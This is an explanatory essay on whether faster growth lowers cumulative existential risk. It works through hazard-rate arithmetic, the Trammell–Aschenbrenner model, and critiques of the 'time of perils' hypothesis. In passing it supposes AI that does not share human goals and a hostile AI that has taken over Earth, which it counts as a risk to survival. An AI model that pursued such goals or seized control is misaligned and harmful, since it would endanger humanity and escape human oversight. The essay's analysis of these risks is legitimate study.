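# Whether faster economic and technological growth lowers cumulative existential risk

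## Hazard rates, cumulative risk and what acceleration means

Economists and moral philosophers study whether faster economic and technological growth makes an existential catastrophe more or less likely in the long run. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. Growth can raise the risk through technologies such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence, but it can also lower the risk through vaccines and the wealth that societies use to pay for safety.

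One intuition is that if danger comes from new technology, a world that develops it more slowly, or stops, should face less danger. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024), the central paper on the question, traces this intuition through environmentalist calls to limit growth and, more recently, calls to pause AI development. The opposing intuition is that, as Aschenbrenner puts it in *The Risks of Stagnation*, "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". The world already has weapons that could ruin it, each year under that threat brings another chance of ruin, and a richer and more capable civilization might escape the danger.

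People who hold these views can agree on every fact about the present year and still disagree, because "risk" and "faster" each have several meanings.

### Risk this year, this century and ever

The hazard rate, written δ, is the probability per unit of time of an existential catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a present-day rate of roughly 0.1% a year, or about one chance in a thousand each year, following an often-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. This figure is more an assumption than a measurement, because no existential catastrophe has happened from which to estimate a frequency. They count only human-caused catastrophes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated in 2019, from the record of large natural disasters and the survival of other mammal species, that the hazard rate from natural causes is below one in 870,000 a year, which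 is at least 870 times smaller than Stern's figure.

To get from the hazard rate to the chance of surviving until some date, multiply together the chances of surviving each moment on the way. Over a short interval dt that chance is 1 − δ dt, and the product over t years comes to

S(t) = e^(−∫₀ᵗ δ(s) ds).

The integral is the area under the hazard curve up to year t. Over all future time, this area is the cumulative risk, X, and the probability of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−X). Cumulative risk is a sum of hazards, so it can exceed 1. The chance that a catastrophe ever happens is 9.5% at X = 0.1 and 63% at X = 1. If X is infinite, a catastrophe is certain.

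Suppose the hazard rate stays at 0.1% a year forever. Over a century the hazards add up to 0.1, and the chance of a catastrophe is about 9.5%. That chance rises to 63% over a thousand years and passes 99.99% over ten thousand. Because the rate never falls, the total area under the hazard curve, X, is infinite, and the chance of surviving forever is zero. Now suppose the rate starts at 0.1% but falls by 1% a year. X is then 0.001 divided by 0.01, or 0.1, the same as for one century at the constant rate, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is about 90%.

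A civilization can survive for ever only if its hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough. If the rate again starts at 0.1%, then drops to a half of that after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300 and so on, it tends to zero, but the area under the curve is still infinite. Such a civilization would have even odds of lasting about 100,000 years, but would eventually perish. Whether the real rate will fall fast enough is disputed in the debate over the "time of perils", the hypothesis that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the present period.

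Which of two futures is safer can depend on whether risk is measured over this year, this century or all time. If the hazard rate is 0.4% a year for thirty years and practically zero afterwards, the risk this year is four times as high as under the flat 0.1% rate. The risk over the century is also higher, at 11.3% against 9.5%. But the chance of surviving indefinitely is almost 89%, compared with zero under the flat rate.

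Published estimates rarely settle the last comparison. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the politician and economist Andrew Leigh cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 existential risk over the coming century. Spread evenly, that is about 0.18% a year, nearly twice Stern's figure, but it doesn't cover later centuries. An estimate of today's hazard rate doesn't settle the comparison either. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main simulation, the rate is again about 0.1% today, climbs for roughly another 25 years, and then falls as a richer society spends more on safety. The probability of surviving for ever is about 65%. The flat and steadily falling curves also began at 0.1%, but their survival probabilities were zero and 90% respectively.

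Which of the three quantities should count depends partly on how far into the future one cares about. In their slides for *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) grant that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology, even in a model where slowing it never helps long-run survival.

### What "faster" can mean

The technology level, A, is an index of how advanced technology is, and the pace is how fast A rises. An acceleration is a faster pace over some range of technology levels that leaves the order of developments unchanged, so the world passes through the same states at different dates. Speeding up vaccines while holding back the tools for engineering pathogens is a different kind of policy because it changes the order of developments. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that such a policy may well lower the risk from pandemics more than speeding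 up or slowing down all research.

Take as the unit of technology the progress that the world would make in one ordinary year, and start from zero today. Five changes to the path then look like this:

| Change | What happens to technology | Level after 10 years | Level after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Rises 1 unit a year | 10 | 50 |
| Brief rise in the level | Runs 10 units ahead during year 5, then returns to its old path | 10 | 50 |
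| Leap forward | Jumps 10 units today, then rises 1 unit a year | 20 | 60 |
| Temporary acceleration | Rises 2 units a year for 10 years, then 1 unit a year | 20 | 60 |
| Permanent acceleration | Rises 2 units a year for ever | 20 | 100 |
| Stagnation | Stays at today's level | 0 | 0 |

If the hazard rate depends only on the technology level, a brief rise in that level replaces the current hazard rate with that of a later state for as long as the rise lasts. Cumulative risk goes up if the later state is more dangerous and down if it is safer. A subsidy that only brings forward projects firms would have finished a few years later roughly fits this case. A recession with a full recovery is roughly the reverse, a temporary fall in the technology level.

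A ten-year leap forward, by contrast, skips ten years and their hazard, and everything later happens ten years earlier. A temporary acceleration moves the world quickly through the technology levels that a leap would skip. A leap is the limiting case of such an acceleration, in which the pace becomes infinite.

By year ten, the leap, the temporary acceleration and the permanent acceleration have all brought the world to the same level. Their later effects differ, and that difference can determine whether survival is possible. A temporary acceleration alters only a finite stretch of the hazard curve, so a cumulative risk that was infinite stays infinite. A permanent acceleration compresses the whole remaining future, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out can make an infinite cumulative risk finite.

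On the same assumption, stagnation freezes the hazard rate at its current level. This is the flat-line case, in which the risk is about 9.5% a century at today's assumed rate and catastrophe is eventually certain. Real stagnation might not even hold the rate steady, because a society keeps changing when one of its technologies stalls. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* gives the example of the movement against nuclear power. Pressure for economic growth continued, so delaying nuclear plants led people to burn more coal rather than use less power.

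The claim that "faster growth lowers existential risk" may therefore be true for one row in the table and false for another, so anyone who makes it needs to specify which row they mean and what the hazard rate depends on.

### State risk and transition risk

Existential risk can be divided into state risk and transition risk, a distinction that the philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have originated in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), according to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*. State risk accrues for as long as the world stays in a given condition. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to strike by 2030 than by 2029. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat man-made dangers, such as a widespread ability to engineer pathogens, in the same way. Transition risk, which Bostrom calls step risk, comes from moving to a new condition, for example by running an experiment at a frontier virology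 laboratory or building an AI with unknown but immediate effects. It generally does not depend on how long the move takes. If all risk were transition risk, stagnation would be safe, and an acceleration might change only when the dangers arrive.

### A short history of the question

In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann considered a halt to dangerous technology but rejected it as contrary to "the whole ethos of the industrial age" (quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, 2023). Trammell and Aschenbrenner date the modern case for slowing down at least to *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report for the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with the world's long-term problems. The case for speeding up draws on an idea from the philosopher Derek Parfit in 1984 and the astronomer Carl Sagan in the 1990s, who described the present as a uniquely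 dangerous period with a possibly very long future beyond it. That description does not by itself imply anything about how fast to move through the dangerous period.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), a writer on the dangers of AI, asked in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* whether worlds with 1% annual growth would fare better than worlds with 4%. "FAI" stands for friendly AI, meaning AI that is safe for humanity. He expected the outcome to depend on a race between friendly and unfriendly AI, and he thought growth would favor unfriendly AI. In his view, safety research needs a long series of insights that build on one another, while the builders of unfriendly AI can divide their work among many people and make up for missing insight with computing power. Extra money and researchers would go to both, but work on unfriendly AI could absorb them better. He wanted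 default timelines that ended in 2055 instead of 2035.

Yudkowsky's argument concerns an unbalanced speed-up, in which growth speeds up one line of research more than another, so a result about balanced accelerations does not refute it. He did not recommend trying to slow the world economy, which he thought would achieve little and might be risky. One commenter doubted that economic growth was the right variable, noting that a cold war between China and the United States would slow growth but strongly speed up research on technologies with military uses.

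Bostrom noted informally in 2014 that faster development means less time under state risk. Aschenbrenner gave the question its first full economic model in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (draft 2019, Global Priorities Institute working paper 2020). In his model, inventors can work on ordinary technology or on safety technology, and a larger economy is more dangerous, all else equal. A society that grows rich enough shifts its effort to safety, so the hazard rate rises and later falls. Faster growth therefore raises risk at first but improves the chance of survival in the long run. However, if risk increases strongly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish rapidly, it may be impossible to avert an eventual catastrophe.

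The December 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner's joint paper with Trammell, begins with a simpler hazard rate that depends only on the level of technology, then adds policy and transition risk. It concludes that the supposed trade-off between growth and survival is "typically illusory". The revised version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) limits this conclusion to growth below the rate that minimizes risk, which is typically positive "and may easily be high". According to a passage from the revision that the business newsletter 2PM quotes in *Strategy* (2026), the risk-minimizing rate can be finite if transition risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

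Other economists have stayed closer to the first intuition. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, stress the need for stronger safeguards against irreversible harm from transformative AI, and under some of their assumptions a representative person would rather not develop it. Leigh, in his May 2026 lecture, asks economists to judge each frontier technology by its effects on the hazard rate as well as on productivity. That is sensible, provided they follow the hazard rate beyond the first few years, because a technology can raise it for a decade and still lower cumulative risk.

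## Risk that depends on the level of technology

In the simplest model of growth and survival, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write it as δ(A) and assume that it is above zero at every level, so no state of technology is perfectly safe. Technology here means know-how in a broad sense, including protective know-how. A world where many people can engineer pathogens may also be able to detect new diseases early, develop vaccines quickly and run a quarantine, and δ(A) reflects the net effect of all these abilities. It rises when new technologies are dangerous on balance and falls when they are protective.

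Nuclear arsenals fit the assumption fairly well. As long as they exist, each year carries some chance of an all-out war, even if nobody designs a new warhead. Engineered pathogens may be becoming a similar kind of risk. In the lecture published by the Australian Treasury, Leigh describes how researchers made horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, by ordering DNA fragments and joining them, which took roughly six months and cost about US$100,000. He also cites 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people, and concludes that such groups have lacked the capability rather than the will. If he is right, the danger from them depends on the level of technology, because it will grow with what a small laboratory can make.

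### Counting risk by level instead of by year

In this model, cumulative risk is

X = ∫₀^∞ δ(A(t)) dt.

This form adds up the risk year by year. One can also add it up level by level. Suppose that technology always rises and never slips back, and write Ȧ for the pace, dA/dt. Crossing a small range of levels dA then takes dA/Ȧ years, just as crossing ten miles at five miles an hour takes two hours. The hazard rate during those years is δ(A), so the range contributes δ(A) × dA/Ȧ to cumulative risk. Summing over every level from today's, A₀, upwards gives

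X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ(A) dA, from A₀ to infinity,

where Ȧ(A) is the pace at the moment when the world reaches level A. In calculus this step is a change of the variable of integration, from time to technology.

The expression no longer contains dates, and the pace appears only in the denominator. Each level has a fixed hazard per year, and the pace determines how many years the world spends at that level. If a level's hazard is 0.3% a year and the world takes a year to cross it, the crossing adds 0.003 to cumulative risk. At double the pace, the crossing takes six months and adds 0.0015.

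Now let the world speed up between two levels, A₁ and A₂, from a pace of Ȧ to a higher pace Ȧ′, and leave the pace at all other levels as it was. Cumulative risk changes by

ΔX = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ′ − 1/Ȧ) dA, from A₁ to A₂.

The hazard rate is positive and the bracket is negative, so the acceleration reduces the risk from every level in the range and leaves the risk from other levels unchanged. A temporary acceleration therefore lowers any finite cumulative risk, even when each level it crosses is more dangerous than the last. An infinite cumulative risk stays infinite, so the acceleration does not reduce the chance of surviving forever in either case. The proof does not establish which case applies to the real world.

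Doubling the pace removes half of the risk in the range, and quadrupling it removes three quarters. A year at double pace brings two ordinary years of progress, so it avoids about one year's hazard. At the assumed present-day rate of 0.1% a year, that lowers cumulative risk by about 0.1 percentage points.

In a leap forward, the skipped levels contribute nothing at all. On a graph of the hazard rate over time, a ten-year leap cuts out a vertical slice ten years wide. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate the effect of such a leap today in their main simulation, where the hazard rate is currently 0.1% and rising by 2% a year. The slice has an area of 0.001 × ∫₀¹⁰ e^(0.02t) dt, or about 0.011. Without it, the probability of survival rises from about 65% to about 65.7%. (The simulated society also spends money on safety, but in the model that spending depends only on where technology stands,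 so the leap still removes ten years of hazard and does nothing else.)

Instantly gaining a decade of progress, which would raise the technology level by about 22%, would raise the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points. That isn't negligible when the whole future is at stake, but it is much less than the slogan "growth is safety" might suggest. The gain can't exceed the risk in the skipped years, so an acceleration helps most just before a dangerous period, even though that is when it looks least attractive.

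### A three-stage example

Suppose that at its ordinary pace the world will spend 50 years at a hazard rate of 0.05% a year, then 50 years at 0.3%, then 100 years at 0.05%, after which it is safe. The three stages contribute 0.025, 0.15 and 0.05 to cumulative risk, for a total of 0.225, so the probability of survival is about 80%.

Doubling the pace through the first two stages shortens each from 50 years to 25, so they contribute 0.0125 and 0.075 to cumulative risk. The third stage still takes a century and contributes 0.05. Cumulative risk falls to 0.1375, and the probability of survival rises to about 87%. Most of the gain comes from the dangerous middle stage. Doubling the pace there alone would raise the probability of survival to 86%, while doubling it in the first stage alone would raise it to only 81%.

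The running totals show how this would look to the people living through it:

| By the end of year | Cumulative hazard, ordinary pace | Cumulative hazard, doubled pace |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 50 | 0.025 | 0.0875 |
| 75 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.175 | 0.1125 |
| 150 | 0.2 | 0.1375 |
| 200 and later | 0.225 | 0.1375 |

The two worlds face the same risk for the first 25 years. The faster one then enters the dangerous stage, and for the next 25 years its hazard rate is six times that of the slower world. Over the first 50 years, the chance of a catastrophe is 8.4% in the faster world and 2.5% in the slower one. The faster world's cumulative risk stays higher until year 75, and it becomes lower after that only because the slower world is by then halfway through the dangerous stage itself.

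Someone living in year 40 would have good reason to think the acceleration was a mistake, because the hazard rate, which they can observe or at least estimate, has jumped. They can't observe the slower world, which would have faced the same danger later and for longer. In their slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this a possible "illusion of risky growth". The word "illusion" fits only if the question is about surviving forever, since the acceleration more than triples the risk over the first 50 years.

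Estimating risk over a longer period would not necessarily correct the mistake. In this example, the cumulative hazard over the coming century would be lower in the faster world (0.1125) than in the slower one (0.175). But if the dangerous stage lasted 150 years at the ordinary pace instead of 50, the hazard over the century would be higher in the faster world (0.2375 against 0.175), even though the acceleration would raise the probability of long-run survival from 59% to 75%. A change that makes humanity safer could therefore raise published estimates of risk "this century."

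### Why a brief rise can do harm

An acceleration is a permanent gain in technology. If the technology level rises and then falls back to its old path, the proof no longer applies, because the world passes through some levels twice.

In the three-stage example, suppose technology jumps ten years ahead at the start of year 40 and falls back to its old path five years later. The world spends those five years in the dangerous stage, with a hazard rate of 0.3% instead of 0.05%. It then returns to the first stage and later goes through the opening years of the dangerous stage again. Cumulative risk rises by 0.0125, from 0.225 to 0.2375. If the world had kept the ten-year jump, cumulative risk would have fallen by 0.005. During the five years after the jump, people could not tell which case they were in, because the technology, the hazard rate and the date are the same in both.

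A brief rise can also lower risk if it comes at the right time. The same jump in year 90 would put the world in the safer third stage for five years and lower cumulative risk by 0.0125. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore call the effect of temporary changes in the level of technology ambiguous, and limit their result to changes that move the world through the sequence faster.

### Stagnation, and being sent back to 1924

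If technological growth stops for good, the time spent at the current level becomes infinite, and so does cumulative risk. A catastrophe is then certain, even if continued growth would have led to safety.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a thought experiment to answer the objection that today's level of technology is a bad place to stop and that an earlier one would have been better. If some shock returned the world to its condition in 1924, when the hazard rate was perhaps much lower, people would have to go through the past century's nuclear standoffs, fossil-fueled industrialization and biotechnological hazards again, unless they stopped there for good. If the world went back repeatedly, one of the replays would presumably end in a catastrophe.

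Their own simulation gives a rough estimate of this. Its first year can represent 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and the cumulative hazard over the 75 years from then to now is about 0.04. At that rate, humanity would have about an even chance of surviving 17 replays of those years and a less than 2% chance of surviving a hundred, because each return repeats part of the risk it had already passed through.

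The stagnation result depends heavily on the frozen hazard rate being above zero, which not everyone finds obvious. On the forum page where Aschenbrenner presented the original paper, one reader's intuition was that the hazard rate would drop close to zero during a thousand-year halt, because nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies. The revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth* addresses this disagreement. Its abstract notes that a growing literature treats stagnation as perfectly safe, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that some risky technology may already exist. According to a line 2PM quotes from the revision, stagnation is safe "only if the current technology state poses no such risks".

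It is hard to believe that current technology poses no risk, but the risk could be well below 0.1% a year. Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk over the coming century, as Leigh reports it, includes about 10 percentage points for AI that does not share human goals and about 3 for engineered pandemics. Much of that comes from technology that does not exist yet. Without the AI risk, about 7% a century remains. Excluding engineered pandemics as well, which is surely too generous given the horsepox experiment, leaves about 4%. A civilization that stayed at those rates would have even odds of lasting about 950 years in the first case and 1,700 in the second. Catastrophe would still be inevitable, but it could take a very long time.

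If technology never becomes safe, faster growth can shorten humanity's expected survival. Imagine a world that can either stay at an annual hazard rate of 0.05% or spend another 50 years there and then move to 0.3% for good. It will eventually perish either way, but its life expectancy is 2,000 years if it stays and about 375 if it moves on. Reaching the higher rate twice as fast, in 25 years, shortens that to about 354. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that accelerations can reduce civilization's life expectancy when that life expectancy is finite. For people who want humanity to last a long time but see no prospect of its lasting forever, stopping growth can be the better choice under the model.

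A temporary halt is also much less serious than a permanent one. It adds the current hazard rate for each year that it lasts. Ten years at 0.1% would add 0.01 to cumulative risk and reduce a 65% chance of survival to about 64.4%. In the abstract of an earlier draft, Aschenbrenner warned that even short-term stagnation could "substantially curtail the future of humanity". At today's assumed hazard rate, the level-only model does not support so strong a claim. A ten-year pause lowers the chance of survival by about as much as a ten-year leap raises it, and if people used the pause to make dangerous technology safer in ways that the model leaves out, the pause could easily reduce risk overall. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, which objects to treating a technological standstill as the safe choice, similarly concedes that standing still and moving ahead both carry risks, and that either risk can be the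 larger one in a particular case.

### When a permanent acceleration makes survival possible

Some, but not all, permanent accelerations can make an infinite cumulative risk finite. In the earlier example, the hazard rate starts at 0.1%, halves after 100 years and falls to a third of its initial value after 200, which is too slow a decline for long-term survival. As a function of technology, this rate is 0.1% divided by (1 + A/100), where A is the amount of progress since today, measured in years at the ordinary pace.

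Permanently doubling the pace of technological progress doesn't help. Each level of technology then contributes half as much risk, but half of an infinite total is still infinite. The same is true of a pace ten or a thousand times as fast. The pace has to keep increasing. If technology initially advances by the same one unit a year but grows exponentially, so that 1 + A/100 rises by 1% a year, the hazard rate falls by 1% a year. This gives a 90% chance of survival.

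Both worlds pass through the same levels of technology in the same order, with the same hazard rate at each. One is certain to perish because it spends too long at each of the later levels, while the other has a 90% chance of survival. Over the first century, their cumulative hazards are 0.069 and 0.063, a difference too small for anyone living then to detect. The gap in their chances of survival comes almost entirely from how technology and risk behave thousands of years from now, about which economists know very little. I put less weight on this result than on the finite case, where the gain from an acceleration comes at the levels the world is crossing at the time.

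### What the proof takes for granted

The argument requires the hazard rate to depend only on the level of technology. Two worlds that reach today's technology, one in 1990 and the other in 2026, must then face the same danger, whatever the second learned in the extra years. *AI acceleration*, an article in the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, relies on this premise in a popular version of the argument. It compares progress to climbing a ladder with dangerous rungs, where a slow climber spends longer on each. Its example is early nuclear weapons, which had fewer safety protocols and controls than today's. A faster world would have had those protocols sooner if they came from better engineering. But if they came from decades of practice in handling the weapons, a faster world would have reached the same arsenals with less of that practice, and so faced more danger at the same level of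 technology.

The same article applies the ladder to AI, arguing that if developing it safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years rather than twenty reduces the time the world is exposed to risk. This follows if AI poses state risk, meaning that each new system leaves the world under a continuing threat until the next one arrives, but not if it poses transition risk.

The model also assumes that the world must eventually pass through every level of technology, so the only choice is how long to stay in the dangerous stage. People who think humanity could agree never to build a particular weapon while developing everything else reject this assumption. They propose a different sequence of technologies, so a proof about moving faster through a fixed sequence does not apply to their proposal.

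Finally, the result requires everything that affects the hazard rate to speed up together. Leigh describes the probability of extinction as depending on two stocks, dangerous capability and defensive capacity. He expects firms and governments to build the first faster than the second, because capability brings them profit and strategic advantage while much of the benefit of defense goes to others. A single index of technology assumes that each level of dangerous capability always comes with the same amount of defense. This is partly true in biology, where Leigh notes that better modeling improves the design of both vaccines and pathogens. Elsewhere the two may be much less closely linked, and then the result no longer follows.

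## Whether the dangerous period ever ends

Faster growth improves the odds of surviving forever only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero. If it never does, a catastrophe is certain at any pace, and growth changes only when it happens. The newsletter 2PM claims that freezing progress "mathematically guarantees eventual catastrophe". That is true if any danger remains after the freeze, but continued growth also guarantees catastrophe if the danger never passes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that their simplest model gives no reason to expect the danger to pass. They write that if technology has so far raised the hazard rate, people who speed it up to improve the odds of survival are acting on "blind hope" that the trend will reverse.

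That hope is called the time of perils hypothesis. Its most thorough critic, the philosopher David Thorstad, takes it to mean that the high risk will last several centuries. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) called the hypothesis "probably false". The later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, finds only that the arguments for the hypothesis are inconclusive.

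### If the danger is permanent

Even if a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, people may care how long civilization lasts. In the earlier example, where the hazard rate rises permanently from 0.05% to 0.3% a year, reaching the higher rate 25 years sooner cuts the world's life expectancy by about 20 years.

Suppose a world waits one more year at hazard rate r₁ before moving permanently to r₂. It gains a year but runs a risk r₁ of losing the 1/r₂ years it could otherwise expect afterwards. The net gain is 1 − r₁/r₂ years, which gives the ten months in the example. If the next state is safer than the present one, the net gain is negative, so waiting shortens life expectancy.

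Trammell and Aschenbrenner find the same effect in their model with safety spending. If the value of extra consumption falls slowly as people grow richer (a curvature of utility below 1), society never spends enough on safety to bring the hazard rate to zero. With a curvature of 0.5 and the other settings of their main simulation, their formula gives a permanent hazard rate of 0.5% a year, or a life expectancy of 200 years. If the rate stayed at today's assumed 0.1%, life expectancy would be 1,000 years. They think the evidence better supports a curvature above 1, which makes long-run survival possible.

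### Stopping before a high peak

One objection to Aschenbrenner's case for growth is that, even if the danger will eventually pass, risk may be low today and rise to a very high peak first, perhaps because of advanced AI. Stopping growth might then be better than continuing it.

Whether continued growth is better than stopping depends on the time horizon. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.05% a year today, and reaching safety requires 50 years at 1%. Those years add 0.5 to cumulative hazard, so the chance of surviving them is 61%. A world that stops growing and stays at today's rate takes 1,000 years to accumulate the same hazard. Stopping therefore gives a better chance of surviving to any date within the next 1,000 years, but a worse chance of surviving to any date after that.

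In general, the number of years to break-even is the total hazard of the peak divided by today's annual hazard rate. If only one world in ten would survive the peak, stopping while the hazard rate is 0.05% a year is the better choice for about 4,600 years. The objection is therefore strong for people who care about the next twenty generations, but it fails for those who care about survival over hundreds of thousands of years, unless humanity can use the halt to lower the peak.

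### How far the hazard rate would have to fall

Natural extinction risk is a useful benchmark because humanity has always lived with it. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated how high it could be from how long humans have survived. Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the natural extinction rate were one in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000 a year, the chance would be about 10%, and they think the true rate is probably below that too. The lower ceiling given earlier, one in 870,000, is based on the survival of the genus *Homo*, which is roughly ten times as old as our species.

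This method can't put a ceiling on the risk from nuclear or biological weapons, which our ancestors never faced. Human-made risk would have to fall by a factor of about 1,900 to reach the ceiling on natural risk if it starts at 20% a century, Thorstad's working figure for a pessimist, or by a factor of 870 if it starts at Stern's figure.

Less ambitious hopes also require a large fall in risk. At 20% a century, the chance of lasting another 10,000 years is about two in ten billion. For even a 10% chance of lasting a million years, the hazard rate would have to average no more than one in 430,000 a year. Anyone who thinks present risk is high and still hopes for a long future must therefore accept some version of the time of perils hypothesis. This isn't evidence that the danger will pass, because a pessimist could just as consistently give up hope of a long future.

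Thorstad uses this point to question whether reducing existential risk is as overwhelmingly valuable as many of his fellow philosophers believe. If the risk stays at 20% a century, humanity can expect only about four more centuries, so preventing a catastrophe now does not secure a vast future. The value of prevention is much higher if the danger ends soon and the later risk is tiny:

| Length of the dangerous period | Chance of getting through it | Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth |
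|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 160 centuries |
| 5 centuries | 33% | 82 centuries |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 27 centuries |
| 20 centuries | 1.2% | 3 centuries |
| 50 centuries | 0.001% | 0.1 centuries |

The last column gives Thorstad's results in centuries of human life at its present value. He assumes that risk after the dangerous period is 0.01% a century, close to the upper bound on natural risk.

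His subject is risk reduction, but the middle column also shows how faster growth could help. Shortening the dangerous period from ten centuries to five, without raising the risk per century, would triple the chance of surviving it.

People who want to maximize the expected number of years that humanity survives can favor faster growth even if they think the dangerous period is unlikely to end. In two of the earlier examples, which begin alike, doubling the pace shortens life expectancy by about 20 years if the danger is permanent, but raises the chance of reaching safety from 80% to 87% in the three-stage case. If only natural risk remains after that, at one in 870,000 a year, the gain is more than 60,000 expected years. On these numbers, doubling the pace increases humanity's expected survival time even if the chance that the danger ends is only one in 3,000.

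Many people distrust reasoning in which a tiny chance of a vast future outweighs everything else. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, and *High risk, low reward* mentions it in connection with small chances of infinite value. People who share this distrust need a positive reason to think the danger will end.

### Why the danger might pass

Thorstad first raises a problem for anyone who expects risk to fall. Pessimists think risk is high because new technology is so destructive. Future technology will probably be far more powerful, so their reasoning suggests risk will rise.

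Some future technologies may protect people better than others endanger them. In a comment on *Summary* (Harris 2023), an EA Forum post condensing Thorstad's paper, Wei Dai argued that a civilization that had discovered nearly everything could build defenses against every known threat and would not be surprised by new inventions. He thought a lasting risk of 10% a century would require a threat that had no defense, or one whose defense would take more resources than any single star system has. He put the chance that such a threat exists at perhaps 20%.

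Under this argument, the dangerous period eventually ends, and faster progress would end it sooner. But the argument covers little of the time before then, when new inventions could still surprise defenders. A surveillance system strong enough to stop every threat might also be dangerous if misused.

Thorstad replies that protective technology can itself add to the danger. To be fully safe from asteroids, humanity would need technology to deflect them, which could also steer one towards Earth. Ord, himself a pessimist, thinks developing it would be a bad idea for this reason. Asteroids are a somewhat special case, because the risk from them is so small that even a slight chance of misuse could outweigh the benefit. Wastewater monitoring for new diseases, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner give as an example of a safety measure, would be harder to turn into a weapon.

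Bostrom has suggested that AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. Thorstad mentions this in a footnote but sets it aside as too large a subject for one paper. A commenter called Larks objected that AI is the main reason people believe in the time of perils. If so, leaving it out seriously weakens the case for calling the hypothesis "probably false". Another reader of Harris's summary, Jeremy Gillen, thought that an AI aligned with human goals should permanently reduce the other existential risks. The commenter titotal replied that an AI that permanently halved a risk of 20% a century would increase the expected value of the future only from four centuries to nine. The AI would have to remove nearly all of the risk to end the time of perils.

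**Better institutions.** Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom. Ord hopes humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad objects that neither explains why such changes should happen soon, or how they would reduce risk by as much as a pessimist needs. Political unity, for example, would change governments' incentives only modestly, because at least two countries contain more than 15% of the world's population and many contain at least 5%. Uniting the world would make the government of any such country responsible for at most twenty times as many people, which would give it at most twenty times as much reason to prevent a catastrophe. Even if risk fell in proportion, the reduction would be far smaller than a pessimist needs.

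The twentyfold limit seems too strict because it measures how much a government cares about risk, not how much risk remains. A real political union of the great powers could remove most of the danger of nuclear war between them at once, but nothing close to one is in prospect.

Thorstad's argument about patience is harder to answer. Some countries have set up citizens' assemblies and commissioners for future generations, and these have had some effect on climate policy. But voters would probably reject a government that was much more patient than they are.

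If people lived on several planets, a disaster on one might spare the others. Suppose two worlds each have an independent 0.1% chance a year of being wiped out, and if one is lost, people from the other can resettle it within a century. The chance of losing both is then about 0.02% a year, and each additional world would lower the chance of losing them all. Sagan thought every surviving civilization would have to become spacefaring, and the astronomer Milan Ćirković regards settlement as the only real prospect for long-term survival.

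The benefit of settling space depends on disasters striking each settlement independently. Thorstad accepts that asteroids and supervolcanoes would do so, but Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at one in 10,000, against one in six for all risks. A colony on Mars would hardly stop a hostile AI that had taken over Earth, and terrorists able to kill everyone on Earth could probably get their pathogen to Mars too. Distances of many light-years might give real protection, but reaching them would take many millennia, and a world facing a 20% risk per century would almost certainly have perished by then. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a reply to Thorstad, Rendall (2024) shares the fear that humanity won't last without "a real game-changer", and doubts that dealing with one risk at a time is enough.

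### Whether richer societies would buy safety

The remaining reason is that people may spend more on safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis. His objections are to Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, in which the hazard rate rises with the output of consumption goods and falls with the output of a separate safety sector.

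Thorstad's main objection is that consumption does not drive the worst risks. It does drive climate change, but the danger from AI grows with advances in machine learning, and the danger from bioterrorism grows with the ability to make and distribute biological material. Slowing technology might therefore reduce these risks more than holding back consumption would. One cannot simply substitute technology for consumption in Aschenbrenner's equations, because technology is an input to both sectors and results about consumption need not apply to it.

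He also argues that moving workers into the safety sector may not be enough without new safety technology, which can carry its own risks. And the model describes what an ideal planner would do, he adds, while real countries have an incentive to let others pay for global safety.

In a footnote to the 2024 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they believe their new model is "robust to this criticism". They are at least partly right about the main objection. In the new model, technology enters the hazard rate directly, and technological progress makes the world more dangerous if society keeps consuming the same share of what it could produce.

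However, the model also assumes that society can always offset this danger by consuming less. In the main simulation, doubling the technology level doubles the hazard rate if society consumes the same share of its potential output. If it consumes the same amount as before and puts all the extra output into safety, the hazard rate halves. Thorstad's doubt about whether money and labor can buy safety applies to this assumption as it did to the old model. In defending the assumption, Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain why it matters but not why it should be true. They note that without it, a catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero, so the pace of growth would make no difference to survival.

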